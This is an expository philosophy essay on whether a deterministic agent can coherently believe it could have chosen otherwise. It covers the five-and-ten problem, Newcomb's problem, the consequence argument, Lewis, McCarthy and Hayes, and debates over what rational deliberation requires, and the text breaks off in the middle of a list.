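# Could I Have Chosen Otherwise? Alternatives, Self-Prediction and Agents Inside the World They Model

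## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, choosing means settling on one of several actions after comparing what each would lead to. This comparison seems to presuppose that the agent could take any of them. But if the agent's reasoning is deterministic, it will produce only one of them, and an agent that knew itself well enough could predict which. Philosophers and decision theorists have therefore asked whether a rational agent can coherently believe that it could have chosen otherwise, what it may believe about a choice it hasn't made yet, and what it should suppose when it imagines choosing differently.

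A choice between two banknotes is enough to bring the difficulty out. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares about nothing except how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to describing agents that are part of the world they act on, discuss this choice under the name of the five-and-ten problem. Plainly the agent should take the ten. Suppose now that its reasoning is a deterministic procedure, for instance a computer program, so that the same input always produces the same output. Three claims about the agent all look true:

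1. It compares two options, taking the five and taking the ten, and treats both as possible.
2. Its procedure, given the input it has, returns exactly one output.
3. It can know its own procedure, and from that it can work out the output.

If the output is "ten", the agent can prove that it will not take the five, yet it treats taking the five as possible. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the puzzle in symbols, where f is the procedure, x is its input and b is the output it actually returns. The agent asks what would happen if f(x) were some other output c, even though an onlooker can see that b is the only possible output.

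The claim about self-knowledge is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, even though few real agents can read their own workings. A standard probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code should already know its own action. They add that less than ideal reasoners can have the same problem. They use this case because the confusion remains even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum, not because they worry that self-knowledge will someday confuse intelligent machines.

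Whether the three claims conflict depends on what "possible" means. If it means "compatible with the procedure and its input", only taking the ten is possible, and an agent that treats both options as possible makes a mistake every time it chooses. If it means "compatible with what the agent has worked out so far", all three claims can be true together while the agent is able to work out the output but has not yet done so. If it means "something the agent would manage to do if it chose to", both bills are possible because both are within reach, however much the agent knows about itself. Each reading has a problem. The first implies that all deliberating agents are mistaken, the second makes choice depend on ignorance, and the third relies on the phrase "if it chose to", which is itself puzzling when the agent provably will not. The word "could" has the same range of meanings.

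### Three separate questions

*Could the agent in fact have chosen otherwise?* This question concerns the agent and the world, regardless of what the agent thinks, and belongs to the long dispute over free will and determinism.

*Can the agent coherently believe that it could have?* The issue is whether beliefs such as "my reasoning is deterministic" and "I can take either bill" fit together. The answer may differ from the answer about the facts. Someone who has not noticed that the ten-dollar bill is glued to the table can coherently but wrongly believe that she could take it. Conversely, an agent might be able to do either thing but know its own habits too well to consider one of them seriously.

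*What should the agent suppose when it evaluates the option it will not take?* This is a question of method. Even an agent with no opinion about free will has to answer it, because it needs a value for the five to compare with the value of the ten. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) includes a blunt version of the question: if a deterministic algorithm were to output something other than what it does, which laws of logic would that break, and what would follow for other algorithms? The paper leaves open whether such questions are meaningful.

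People seem to manage without an answer. A woman who knows she will take the ten might think that taking the five would get her five dollars, or she might think something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. Either way, she rates the five as worse and takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a formal agent can instead take the five, know that it will, and stick with that choice because it believes something absurd about the ten. The proof comes later. The question of method matters in practice because a wrong supposition about an option can be the reason the agent does not take it.

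### Options, deliberation and determinism

An *option* is an action that the agent treats as one of those it is choosing among. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* follows the common practice of representing options as mutually exclusive propositions, such as "I take the five" and "I take the ten".

Many definitions ask for more than this, and the extra condition often contains the disputed word "can". David Lewis held in 1981 that an agent's options are the most specific propositions that he "can act at will" to make true. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that this ignores what the agent knows. If I raise my hand, I also make it true that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This proposition is more specific than the proposition that I raise my hand, so the simpler one doesn't count as an option under Lewis's definition. Every option would then include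 Caesar's crossing, which is absurd if raising my hand is a way of betting that he crossed. Schwarz therefore requires that no option entail a fact that is outside the agent's control and that she is not certain of. He also mentions a rival condition from Richard Jeffrey and Howard Sobel, that the agent must be certain she can make the proposition true.

All of these definitions use "can". The definition adopted here avoids the word, which leaves open whether a deterministic agent has more than one option. The drawback, as Schwarz illustrates, is that if options depend only on the agent's beliefs, the theory might recommend flying to someone who falsely believes she can fly. That would be a serious fault in a theory of what people ought to do, but it matters less when the question is what an agent may believe while it chooses.

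*Deliberation* is reasoning aimed at deciding what to do, while forecasting is reasoning about what one will do. A friend who knows the agent's tastes can forecast that it will take the ten. The agent could make the same forecast about itself from the same evidence without having decided anything. How far an agent can deliberate about a choice while also forecasting it is disputed.

*Determinism* is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* takes "fixes" to mean "logically entails", in a sense broad enough to include mathematical consequence. It warns against confusing determinism with fatalism or predictability. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas determinism allows that what happens tomorrow depends on what people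 do today. A finite creature inside a deterministic world may be unable to predict it, because tiny differences in the starting conditions can grow into large ones. Parts of a world without deterministic laws may also be easy to predict.

A procedure is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. A program can do this reliably even if the physics beneath it involves some chance. The five-and-ten problem requires only a deterministic procedure, whereas arguments about free will usually start from a deterministic world, in which the distant past and the laws of nature together entail the agent's action.

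### Credence and supposition

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent also has conditional credences, which measure how likely it takes one thing to be on the assumption of another. The credence in a state S given an action A is the credence in both together divided by the credence in A:

Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the formula applies only when the probability of A is not zero. If an agent is certain it will not take the five, its credence in taking it is 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

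A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if something false were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) opens with the example of what would have happened if Martin Luther King had died when he was stabbed in 1958. An agent comparing two actions first supposes that it takes one, then that it takes the other. At least one of these suppositions will turn out to be contrary to fact, but the agent may not know which while it is still choosing.

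We can suppose the same proposition in two ways and reach opposite conclusions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the two ways with Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. If we suppose that the attempts did succeed in 1944, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using the weapons, because we know he never used one. This is *indicative* supposition, in which we add the supposed fact to our beliefs and change the rest as little as possible. If we instead ask what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used the weapons. This is *subjunctive* supposition, in which we start from a world like ours up to the relevant time, let it depart just enough for the supposed event to occur, and follow it forward from there.

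### Agents outside and inside the world

Textbook decision theory tends to treat the agent as acting on the world from outside it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

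Choosing well is easy to define for Alexei. He goes through the possible inputs, sees what the function returns for each, and presses the buttons that score highest. Mathematicians write this operation as *arg max*, the argument (input) that gives a function its greatest value. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works the same way. It sends out actions, receives observations and rewards, and weighs every environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI is not computable, so it is a different kind of thing from the environments it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI *dualistic*, meaning that they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

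Emmy, by contrast, is an *embedded* agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clean boundary where inputs enter and outputs leave, and she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She is built from the same parts as everything else, so she can reason about and even alter herself. Above all, she has no function to maximise, only a single world in which her choice of action is one more fact.

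For Alexei, choosing between the banknotes is a game with two buttons, and a table with two rows describes it completely: one button pays five and the other pays ten. Both rows are true whichever button he presses. In the embedded version, Demski and Garrabrant write the world as a short program that contains the agent's program and pays out whatever amount the agent selects. The world program runs once and gives one result, and nothing in the run corresponds to the other row of the table. To recover the table, someone has to remove the agent from the world program and leave a gap where different choices could go. Demski and Garrabrant consider this step "most of the work", but people who set decision problems do it without noticing because they stand outside the problem.

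Demski and Garrabrant think the untaken option remains a puzzle even if it is simply an artefact of how people describe problems, a possibility they take seriously. Intelligent agents in the real world do *something* when they decide, and calling their counterfactuals subjective inventions does not explain what they do.

Being embedded is also different from being deterministic. Alexei's brain may be as deterministic as any program, in which case he too will press only one button. This causes him no trouble because he is reasoning about the game, which does not contain his brain. Emmy is reasoning about a world that contains hers, so she may come across her own decision while studying that world.

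### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

If Emmy can study herself as part of the world, others can study her too and predict what she will do. Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice; in the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scanned her brain the night before. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what the opaque box contains.

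| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* is the rule to choose the option that would be the best news to learn one had taken. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* quotes Jeffrey's reason for treating a choice like a piece of news: "you make the news". To find how good the news would be, the agent weights each outcome by her credence in it conditional on the option, which amounts to supposing the option indicatively. Kment works the sums for an agent who is 99 per cent confident that the prediction is right, counting each dollar as one unit of value:

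- Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

So evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. With these payoffs, it would recommend the same even if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as the agent is more than 50.05 per cent confident that the prediction is correct, whichever option she takes.

*Causal decision theory* is the rule to choose the option with the best expected causal effects. The agent's action does not affect the contents of the opaque box, so she assigns the same credence, q, to the million being there whichever option she is evaluating.

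- Opaque box only: q × 1,000,000.
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both is better by exactly $1,000, whatever q is. Philosophers have disagreed about the two recommendations for more than fifty years.

In the banknote case, evidential and causal decision theory agree that ten dollars is better than five. But they differ in how they evaluate an option the agent will not take, and each runs into a different difficulty. Evidential decision theory requires a conditional credence, and the formula above does not define one once the agent is certain she will not take the option. The best-known form of causal decision theory, as Kment describes it, requires a counterfactual about what would happen if she took it. Normally that means imagining a world with the same past and the same laws in which she acts differently. Under determinism no such world exists,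 so the imagined world must have a different past or different laws.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out a third approach, which starts from the fact that the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's decision procedure. When the agent imagines acting differently, she must therefore also imagine a different forecast. To do that, she needs a way to work out what would follow if an algorithm produced a different output from the one it does.

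## What "could have chosen otherwise" means

We can ask what would have followed from a different choice without claiming that the agent could have made it. People do also claim that agents could have chosen differently, and in *Ethics* (1912) the philosopher G. E. Moore tried to work out what they mean. He began with two things he had not done one morning. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes, but he could not have run two miles in five. Similarly, a cat could have climbed a tree that a dog could not, even if neither climbed it. Anyone who insists that nothing could have happened except what did happen must deny these differences, and Moore thought that was plainly wrong.

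He did not infer that determinism is false. If everything has a cause, then nothing else could have happened in one sense of "could", but other things could have happened in the sense that separates the cat from the dog. Both claims can be true if the word has two senses, as it may.

### "If I had chosen"

Moore suggested that "I could have" is often short for "I would have, if I had chosen". Philosophers call the general version of this idea the *conditional analysis*:

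*An agent could have done X if and only if the agent would have done X, had the agent chosen to do X.*

Determinism is compatible with "could" in this sense. Suppose a man's reasoning is deterministic and he stays at home. It may still be true that he would have gone for a walk if he had chosen to, because that depends on whether his legs work and the door opens. Moore used the same point against fatalism. A criminal would have avoided his crime if he had chosen to, but a sick man would not have avoided his illness by choosing to. Blame can therefore do some good in the criminal's case, by influencing what people choose, even if causes fixed both the crime and the illness.

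J. L. Austin gave the best-known hard case in a footnote to "Ifs and Cans" (1956). A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He chose to hole it and he tried, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had chosen to, yet it seems true that he could have. Austin meant that particular putt, with conditions exactly as they were. A defender of the analysis might reply that the golfer nearly always holes putts of this length, but that shows a general skill, which he keeps even when he misses, and doesn't settle whether this putt could have gone in.

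Keith Lehrer's "Cans without Ifs" (1968) gives the opposite kind of counterexample. Someone offers a man a bowl of small red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would take a sweet if he chose to. The analysis therefore implies that he could have taken one, but he was unable to.

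Moore had anticipated the general complaint that even if we would have acted differently had we chosen to, we must also have been able to *choose* differently. One of his answers was to apply the analysis again, so that someone could have chosen X if she would have chosen it had she chosen to make that choice. He had in mind the effort people sometimes make to bring themselves to a decision. This answer doesn't help with the sweets, because we can still ask whether the man was able to make that effort. Each further application adds another choice that he may have been unable to make.

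Moore's other answer was that we often call an event possible when nobody can know for certain that it won't happen. We hardly ever know for certain what we will choose, so in this sense we could nearly always choose differently. Moore thought this mattered in practice, because people who are sure they won't do what they ought to do are less likely to do it. But this kind of possibility depends on what anyone can know, so if the man's doctor knows for certain that he will leave the sweets alone, Moore's condition fails even if the man is still undecided. Moore ended the chapter unsure whether any of these senses was enough for free will.

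### The consequence argument

The most influential argument that determinism rules out acting otherwise, now called the *consequence argument*, does not rely on any definition of "could". *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) presents it with the example of a judge who can spare a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a time T. The judge thinks it over calmly and keeps his hand down. Nobody has tied him up, drugged him or pressured him. The argument gets its name because it treats his act as a consequence of the laws of nature and the distant past.

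Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics together. To *render a proposition false* is to bring about something that is sufficient for its falsity. The argument then runs:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
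3. If premise 2 is true, then if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, he could have rendered the conjunction of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that conjunction false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand at T.

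The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is true by the definition of determinism. Premises 2 and 3 rest on the fact that a raised hand is an observable difference in the state of the world. Premise 4 is true by logic, because if P₀ and L together entail P, anything sufficient to make P false is also sufficient to make the conjunction of P₀ and L false. *van Inwagen on Free Will* quotes a later version of premise 2 that contains no counterfactual. In this version, from van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will*, it is not possible that the judge raises his hand and P is true.

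The dispute is mostly about premises 5 and 6. To support premise 5, van Inwagen considers the conjunction "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". He could make this false only by visiting Alaska, because he can't change what happened to the Armada. In general, he argues, if someone can falsify the conjunction of a truth about the time before his birth and a second proposition, he must be able to falsify the second proposition.

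To support premise 6, he imagines a physicist who could build an accelerator to send protons faster than light, but never does because of the cost. Suppose that, as a result, nothing ever travels faster than light. "Nothing travels faster than light" is then true, but it isn't a law of physics, since somebody could have run an experiment that refuted it. He concludes that a proposition is not a law if anyone can render it false.

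A defender of the conditional analysis would translate each "could" in the argument into "would have, if he had chosen". Van Inwagen replies that the translated premise 6 still looks true, because a judge who chose to falsify a law of physics would fail. If some premise did become false in translation, he would take that as evidence that the translation was wrong, because he has argued for each premise independently. If the two sides disagree only about the premises and the analysis, they are at a standoff. The examples of the golfer and the man with the sweets are separate reasons to distrust the analysis, but they don't support the premises.

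If the argument is sound, determinism implies that nobody has ever been able to do anything except what they did. Whether the judge could have raised his hand would then depend partly on physics, so facts about his health, his state of mind and the courtroom could not settle it. The argument also relies on a notion of ability that van Inwagen admits he cannot analyse. He limits the argument's scope by excluding from the "laws of physics" any laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, and he leaves open whether determinism based on such laws would be compatible with free will.

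### Lewis's reply

In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), David Lewis defended the view that the judge could have raised his hand even if determinism is true. He distinguished two claims about what the judge is able to do:

- *Weak claim:* he is able to do something such that, if he did it, some event would have violated a law.
- *Strong claim:* he is able to break a law, meaning that his act would itself violate a law or would cause an event that did.

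Lewis accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one. On his 1979 theory of counterfactuals, if the judge had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before T, when a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. Raising his hand would not have caused the violation, because the violation would have come first, and raising a hand does not itself break a law. The judge therefore doesn't need the power to break a law, such as by making protons travel faster than light, to be able to raise his hand.

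The same distinction applies to "render false". In the weak sense, the judge can render L false, because he can do something such that L would have been false if he had done it, so premise 6 fails. In the strong sense, his act or one of its effects would have to falsify L. Raising his hand would falsify the conjunction of P₀ and L, since that conjunction entails that his hand stays down. It wouldn't falsify L by itself, because the laws allow his hand to go up after a different past. So in the strong sense premise 5 fails. The difference doesn't show in the examples of Alaska and the accelerator, because in each of them the act or its effect falsifies the proposition, and so both senses apply.

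Lewis's reply commits him to saying that people in a deterministic world can do things they would do only if a law had failed shortly beforehand. His opponents think this amounts to an ability to work miracles. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, disagrees. She thinks the problem is instead that Lewis's own view of what laws are leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. Her remedy is a broadly conditional account of ability, which brings the discussion back to Moore. An incompatibilist (someone who thinks free will and determinism cannot both be true) will then object that, given determinism, the judge's *choosing* to raise his hand would also have required a violation of a law.

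Lewis's 1981 argument, if it works, blocks a proof that the judge lacked an ability, but it doesn't explain what it is to have the ability. Lewis sketched an answer in an outline that came to light after his death in 2001. *Nihil Obstat*, by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, reports his proposal that someone is able to do a thing if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". Presumably a locked door is an obstacle and a mild dislike of red sweets is not. Whether a phobia counts is less clear, and will depend on how we understand "robust".

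### "Can" for machines

Someone who builds a machine that chooses among the things it can do needs a definition of "can" that the machine is able to use. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, required that an intelligent program be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They represented the world as a network of automata, simple devices that change state by fixed rules and send each other signals along lines. Their definition is roughly this:

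*An automaton can bring about a condition if, once we cut its output lines and feed in signals from outside, some sequence of signals would eventually bring the condition about.*

They illustrate it with three connected automata. In slightly simplified form, Automaton 2 keeps a running total that starts at 0. Automaton 1 sends it a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, while Automaton 3 sends it only zeros. The total therefore goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, never reaching 1. If we cut the line from Automaton 1 and feed in a 1 at the first step, the total becomes 1, so Automaton 1 *can* make the total 1, although it never will. If we cut the line from Automaton 3 instead, Automaton 1 still sends its 2 at the first step, and no signal on Automaton 3's line can lower the total, so Automaton 3 cannot make it 1. This is Moore's distinction between the cat and the dog, drawn in a system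 where every step is determined.

Whether a person can do something depends on where we cut his connection to the world. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If we could cut at an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he could not dial the President's private number unless he knew it. McCarthy and Hayes point out that if we keep narrowing "can" in this way, we end with a useless sense in which a person can do only what he actually does. They thought that several of the wider senses were useful and that no single one was best. The man with the sweets can take one if we cut at the nerves to his arm, but not if we cut at a point before the phobia has its effect.

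The definition also depends on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one automaton and all the bodies as another. They argue that a system rarely has two very different divisions into loosely connected parts, so there is an objective reason to prefer the usual division into people and things. This argument is more convincing for people in a room than for the parts of a single brain, which may not be loosely connected.

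In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains "could" by describing how a simple planning program searches. The program starts from the present state, works out which states it could reach through its available actions, and labels them "reachable". It has to treat the actions themselves as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky argues that human brains do something similar, and that the feeling of being able to do something is what this label is like from the inside. On this view, "I could reach X" means that I could reach it by taking some action, if I wanted to.

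His hard case is a man near a cliff who will never choose to jump. Yudkowsky accepts both "he could jump off the cliff" and "it is physically impossible that he will jump". The first is about what would follow from an action the man can consider, and the second is about what his brain will select. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that choosing does not require that a different choice was physically possible. He also warns against confusing this "could" with the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability and has nothing to do with what anyone wants.

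Another commenter, Scott Aaronson, objected that our brains may never consider many of the things we could do, such as jumping off the cliff in a clown suit. If "could" refers only to options that a search has labelled, nobody could do anything they hadn't thought of. Extending it to everything the search might have labelled would require explaining "might". Labels can also be wrong. A woman who became paralysed in her sleep may wake up and treat raising her arm as an available action. To explain her mistake, we have to ask what would happen if she tried, which is close to Moore's analysis. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed the resemblance and identified its position with classical compatibilism, the tradition that includes the conditional analysis.

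Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) sketches computational models of choice in a mechanical universe, and his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* explains the idea more briefly. In his example, an agent in a deterministic computer simulation can go one way and reach some fruit, or go the other way and fall off a cliff. The agent works out what would happen in each case, and that is why it goes to the fruit and never over the cliff. For Drescher, that process *is* choosing. He thinks that saying the agent made no choice because the result was already determined is like saying a calculator isn't really adding because the sum was already determined.

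Say that a past state of the universe has property Q if the laws imply that a billion years later Drescher's hand is up. The state a billion years ago had Q if he raises his hand now, and lacked Q if he keeps it down. Drescher claims to have as much choice about whether that state had Q as about whether his hand goes up, although he doesn't change or cause the past either way. Many compatibilists would resist this conclusion. Applied to the judge, it means that a different choice would have gone with a different P₀ and the same laws. Premise 5 of the consequence argument then fails for another reason, because the judge could have done something such that P₀, and not L, would have been false. Drescher concedes that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the relation he calls "would be-if", which the talk does not provide.

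### A chess program that could have moved otherwise

Suppose a small chess program runs on a deterministic computer. It lists the legal moves, tries each one on an internal copy of the board, scores the results and stores the best move in a memory cell. An output line carries the contents of that cell to a referee program, which updates the real board and rejects illegal moves. In the current position, the program's rook can take either a queen or a pawn, and taking the queen scores higher. Its knight cannot legally move because that would expose the king to attack. The program takes the queen and records the belief "I could have taken the pawn."

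The table shows whether that belief is true on each reading and compares it with the belief that the program could have moved the knight. The last column is about a modified program in which a filter deletes every pawn capture from the list before the search begins.

| What "could have" means | Take the pawn | Move the knight | Take the pawn, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same past and laws allow the move | False | False | False |
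| The move would have happened if the program had chosen it | True | False | True |
| The move would have happened if the output line had carried it | True | False | True |
| The search examined the move as an available action | True | False | False |
| The program had not yet ruled the move out | True until the search ends | False after the legality check | False after the filter runs |

The filter is the software counterpart of the phobia. If the memory cell had held the pawn capture, the computer would have sent it and the referee would have accepted it, but the filter guarantees that the cell never holds it. So the belief is true under the conditional analysis, even for the filtered program, but false under the search reading.

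We can build a counterpart to Austin's putt by adding a faulty output line that sometimes scrambles the program's move. The program may then choose the pawn capture but fail to make it, so the conditional is false on that occasion. By McCarthy and Hayes's test, the program can still make the capture, provided we make the cut after the fault.

Lewis's weak claim also applies here. If the program had taken the pawn, a tiny violation of the laws might have changed a charge in the computer's memory just beforehand. But the computer would then have departed from its own program. As a mathematical procedure, the program returns the queen capture for this position whatever happens to the charges, so Lewis's reply applies better to the physical machine than to the procedure. On Drescher's account, the program had a choice because it selected the queen capture by comparing what would follow from each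 capture.

A determinist has to reject the reading in the table's top row for any move the program did not make. She can consistently accept all the other readings, along with Lewis's weak claim and Drescher's account of choice. An incompatibilist can agree that the beliefs are true on those other readings and still hold that free will requires the top-row reading.

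## Whether deliberating requires believing that several options are open

The chess program recorded the belief "I could have taken the pawn" after it had moved. A person who is still making up her mind seems to believe something similar about every option she is considering. Several philosophers have argued that she must believe it in the very sense that a determinist has to reject, the one on which the same past and the same laws allow each option. If they are right, a determinist is in trouble whenever she thinks about what to do. Their argument runs:

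1. To deliberate rationally about two incompatible options, an agent must believe of each option that she can take it.
2. If determinism is true, an agent can take only the option that she will in fact take.
3. So a determinist who accepts premise 2 believes that there is an option she cannot take.
4. So when she deliberates, she either lacks a belief that rational deliberation requires or contradicts herself.

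Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, finds versions of this argument in Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet, Hector-Neri Castañeda, Nicholas Denyer and Peter van Inwagen. Taylor argued in the 1960s that someone who deliberates must think the action is up to her, and that she can't think so if she believes earlier conditions have already settled it. Van Inwagen concluded in *An Essay on Free Will* that anyone who rejects free will faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

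The dispute is about whether a rational agent can deliberate while believing that factors beyond her control determine what she does, not about whether determinism is true. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, calls the view that she can *deliberation compatibilism* and the view that she can't *deliberation incompatibilism*. Castañeda allowed that the belief in open options might be an illusion, in which case practical thinking would require us to hold a false belief.

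The consequence argument is meant to establish premise 2. A determinist who accepts Moore's conditional analysis or Lewis's reply rejects that premise, and so avoids the contradiction. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that she avoids it even if premise 2 is true, because a rational person can have a false belief about what determinism implies. The difficulty is for people who think they never have real alternatives, whom he calls *leeway sceptics*. From here on, "the determinist" means someone who accepts both determinism and premise 2, so whether she contradicts herself when she deliberates depends on whether premise 1 is true.

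### The two doors

Van Inwagen supported premise 1 with a thought experiment. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and that the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. It seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, although he can wonder which handle to try. According to van Inwagen, this is because the man does not believe, of each door, that he can leave by it.

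Taylor gives a similar example. A soldier knows that today's order about carrying arms has been posted and will be enforced, but he has not read it. He can guess whether he will carry a weapon today, but he cannot deliberate about whether to carry one.

Like the man in the room, the determinist thinks that all but one of her options are closed and doesn't know which one is open. If he cannot deliberate, it is unclear why she could. Chevarie-Cossette reports that almost everyone in the debate accepts the verdict about cases like the two doors, with Karen Nielsen as an exception. Deliberation compatibilists have therefore mostly tried to explain why the man cannot deliberate without implying that the determinist cannot either.

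### Open relative to what?

Kapitan agrees that a deliberator takes her options to be open, but he disagrees with Taylor and van Inwagen about what this means. An action is *contingent relative to* a set of facts or beliefs if the set implies neither that the action will happen nor that it won't. On the view Kapitan opposes, the deliberator believes her action is contingent relative to everything that has been the case up to now. Kapitan thinks she need only take it to be contingent relative to what she believes. He imagines a hiker at a fork whose companion asks whether he knows of anything that will cause him to go left or right. The hiker says no, and adds that it is up to him "as far as I can tell."

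Kapitan also thinks the charge of inconsistency owes some of its appeal to two mistakes. A determinist at the fork believes that whatever she does is already determined, and the first mistake is to infer that she believes this of going left or of going right. The second is to confuse two meanings of "she does not believe that going left is determined". It may mean that she has no such belief, which is plausible for anyone still deliberating, or that she believes going left is *not* determined, which a determinist might have to deny.

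Avoiding these mistakes does not end the dispute, as Kapitan recognises. Suppose the hiker does believe, of each path, that nothing in the past determines whether he will take it, and also believes that he will take one of them. He then believes that some future action of his is undetermined, and no determinist can consistently believe that. So Kapitan has to show that a weaker belief is enough for deliberation. He proposes that an agent takes an action to be open if and only if she presumes two things:

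- *Efficacy:* she would perform the action if she chose to, and otherwise would not.
- *Contingency:* no set of her beliefs implies that she will perform the action or that she won't.

The efficacy condition resembles Moore's analysis of "could", and Kapitan uses an example to explain why it isn't enough by itself. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes chocolate, knows that it gives her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not open to her, even though her choice would be effective. Her case is like that of the man with the red sweets, except that chocolate isn't open to her because of her belief about what she will choose, not because of her aversion.

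The contingency condition concerns what an agent thinks she believes, because people lose track of their beliefs. At ten in the morning, Mr Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three. By two he has forgotten, and he starts to deliberate about playing golf at three. His beliefs together rule out golf, but he can still deliberate about it because he doesn't notice this. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* likens Kapitan's account to those that explain why we seem free when we deliberate by our ignorance of what we will decide. Kapitan accepts that, on his account, an omniscient being could not deliberate.

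Nadia has 32 flavours left to choose from. Suppose an astrologer convinces her that it is already determined that she will not choose one of them, but doesn't tell her which. If deliberation required her to believe that every option was undetermined, she could no longer deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this conclusion unreasonable. Nadia is hungry and has preferences, she will get whichever flavour she chooses, and she will choose well only if she thinks about it. He says the same if she believes that her choice of exactly one flavour is already determined. His opponents may not share this intuition, and he suggests that experimental psychology may have to settle the matter.

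Kapitan appeals to efficacy to explain the case of the two doors, since the man does not presume that he would leave by whichever door he chose. The contingency condition does not explain the case, because nothing the man believes implies that he will leave by the left door or that he won't.

### Deliberation that makes a difference

Dana Nelkin argues, in a 2004 paper and a 2011 book, that a rational deliberator must believe that she has several alternatives and that her deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among them, meaning that it explains why she takes one and not another. If I think about a lunch menu and order an appetiser, my thinking explains why I ordered that and not a salad. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, quotes her as saying that the man facing the two doors can deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but not about which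 door to open, "or even which door to decide to open". His deliberation may explain why some door opened, but it can't explain why the left one opened and not the right, since that depends on which one is locked.

Derk Pereboom, in work published in 2008 and 2014, combines an openness condition with an efficacy condition. In the 2014 version, an agent who deliberates rationally about a set of options must meet both:

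- *Openness:* for each option, she is not certain that she will take it and not certain that she won't. Her taking it is also consistent with everything she treats as settled, or at least she does not believe that it is inconsistent.
- *Efficacy:* for each option, she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it on the basis of that deliberation.

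A deliberator treats something as settled when she believes it and disregards any remaining doubt for the purpose of deliberating. The last clause of the openness condition allows for people who, like Mr Hawkins, miss a conflict among their own beliefs. The condition excludes only certainty, so it leaves open whether a deliberator may assign her options probabilities between 0 and 1. It includes the words "under normal conditions" because people can deliberate while suspecting that they won't do what they judge best. Cohen's example is a millionaire who deliberates about how much to give to charity, although she thinks she may give less than she should.

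The man in the room meets the openness condition. To meet the efficacy condition, he would have to believe both of these conditionals:

- If I judged it best to leave by the left door, I would leave by the left door.
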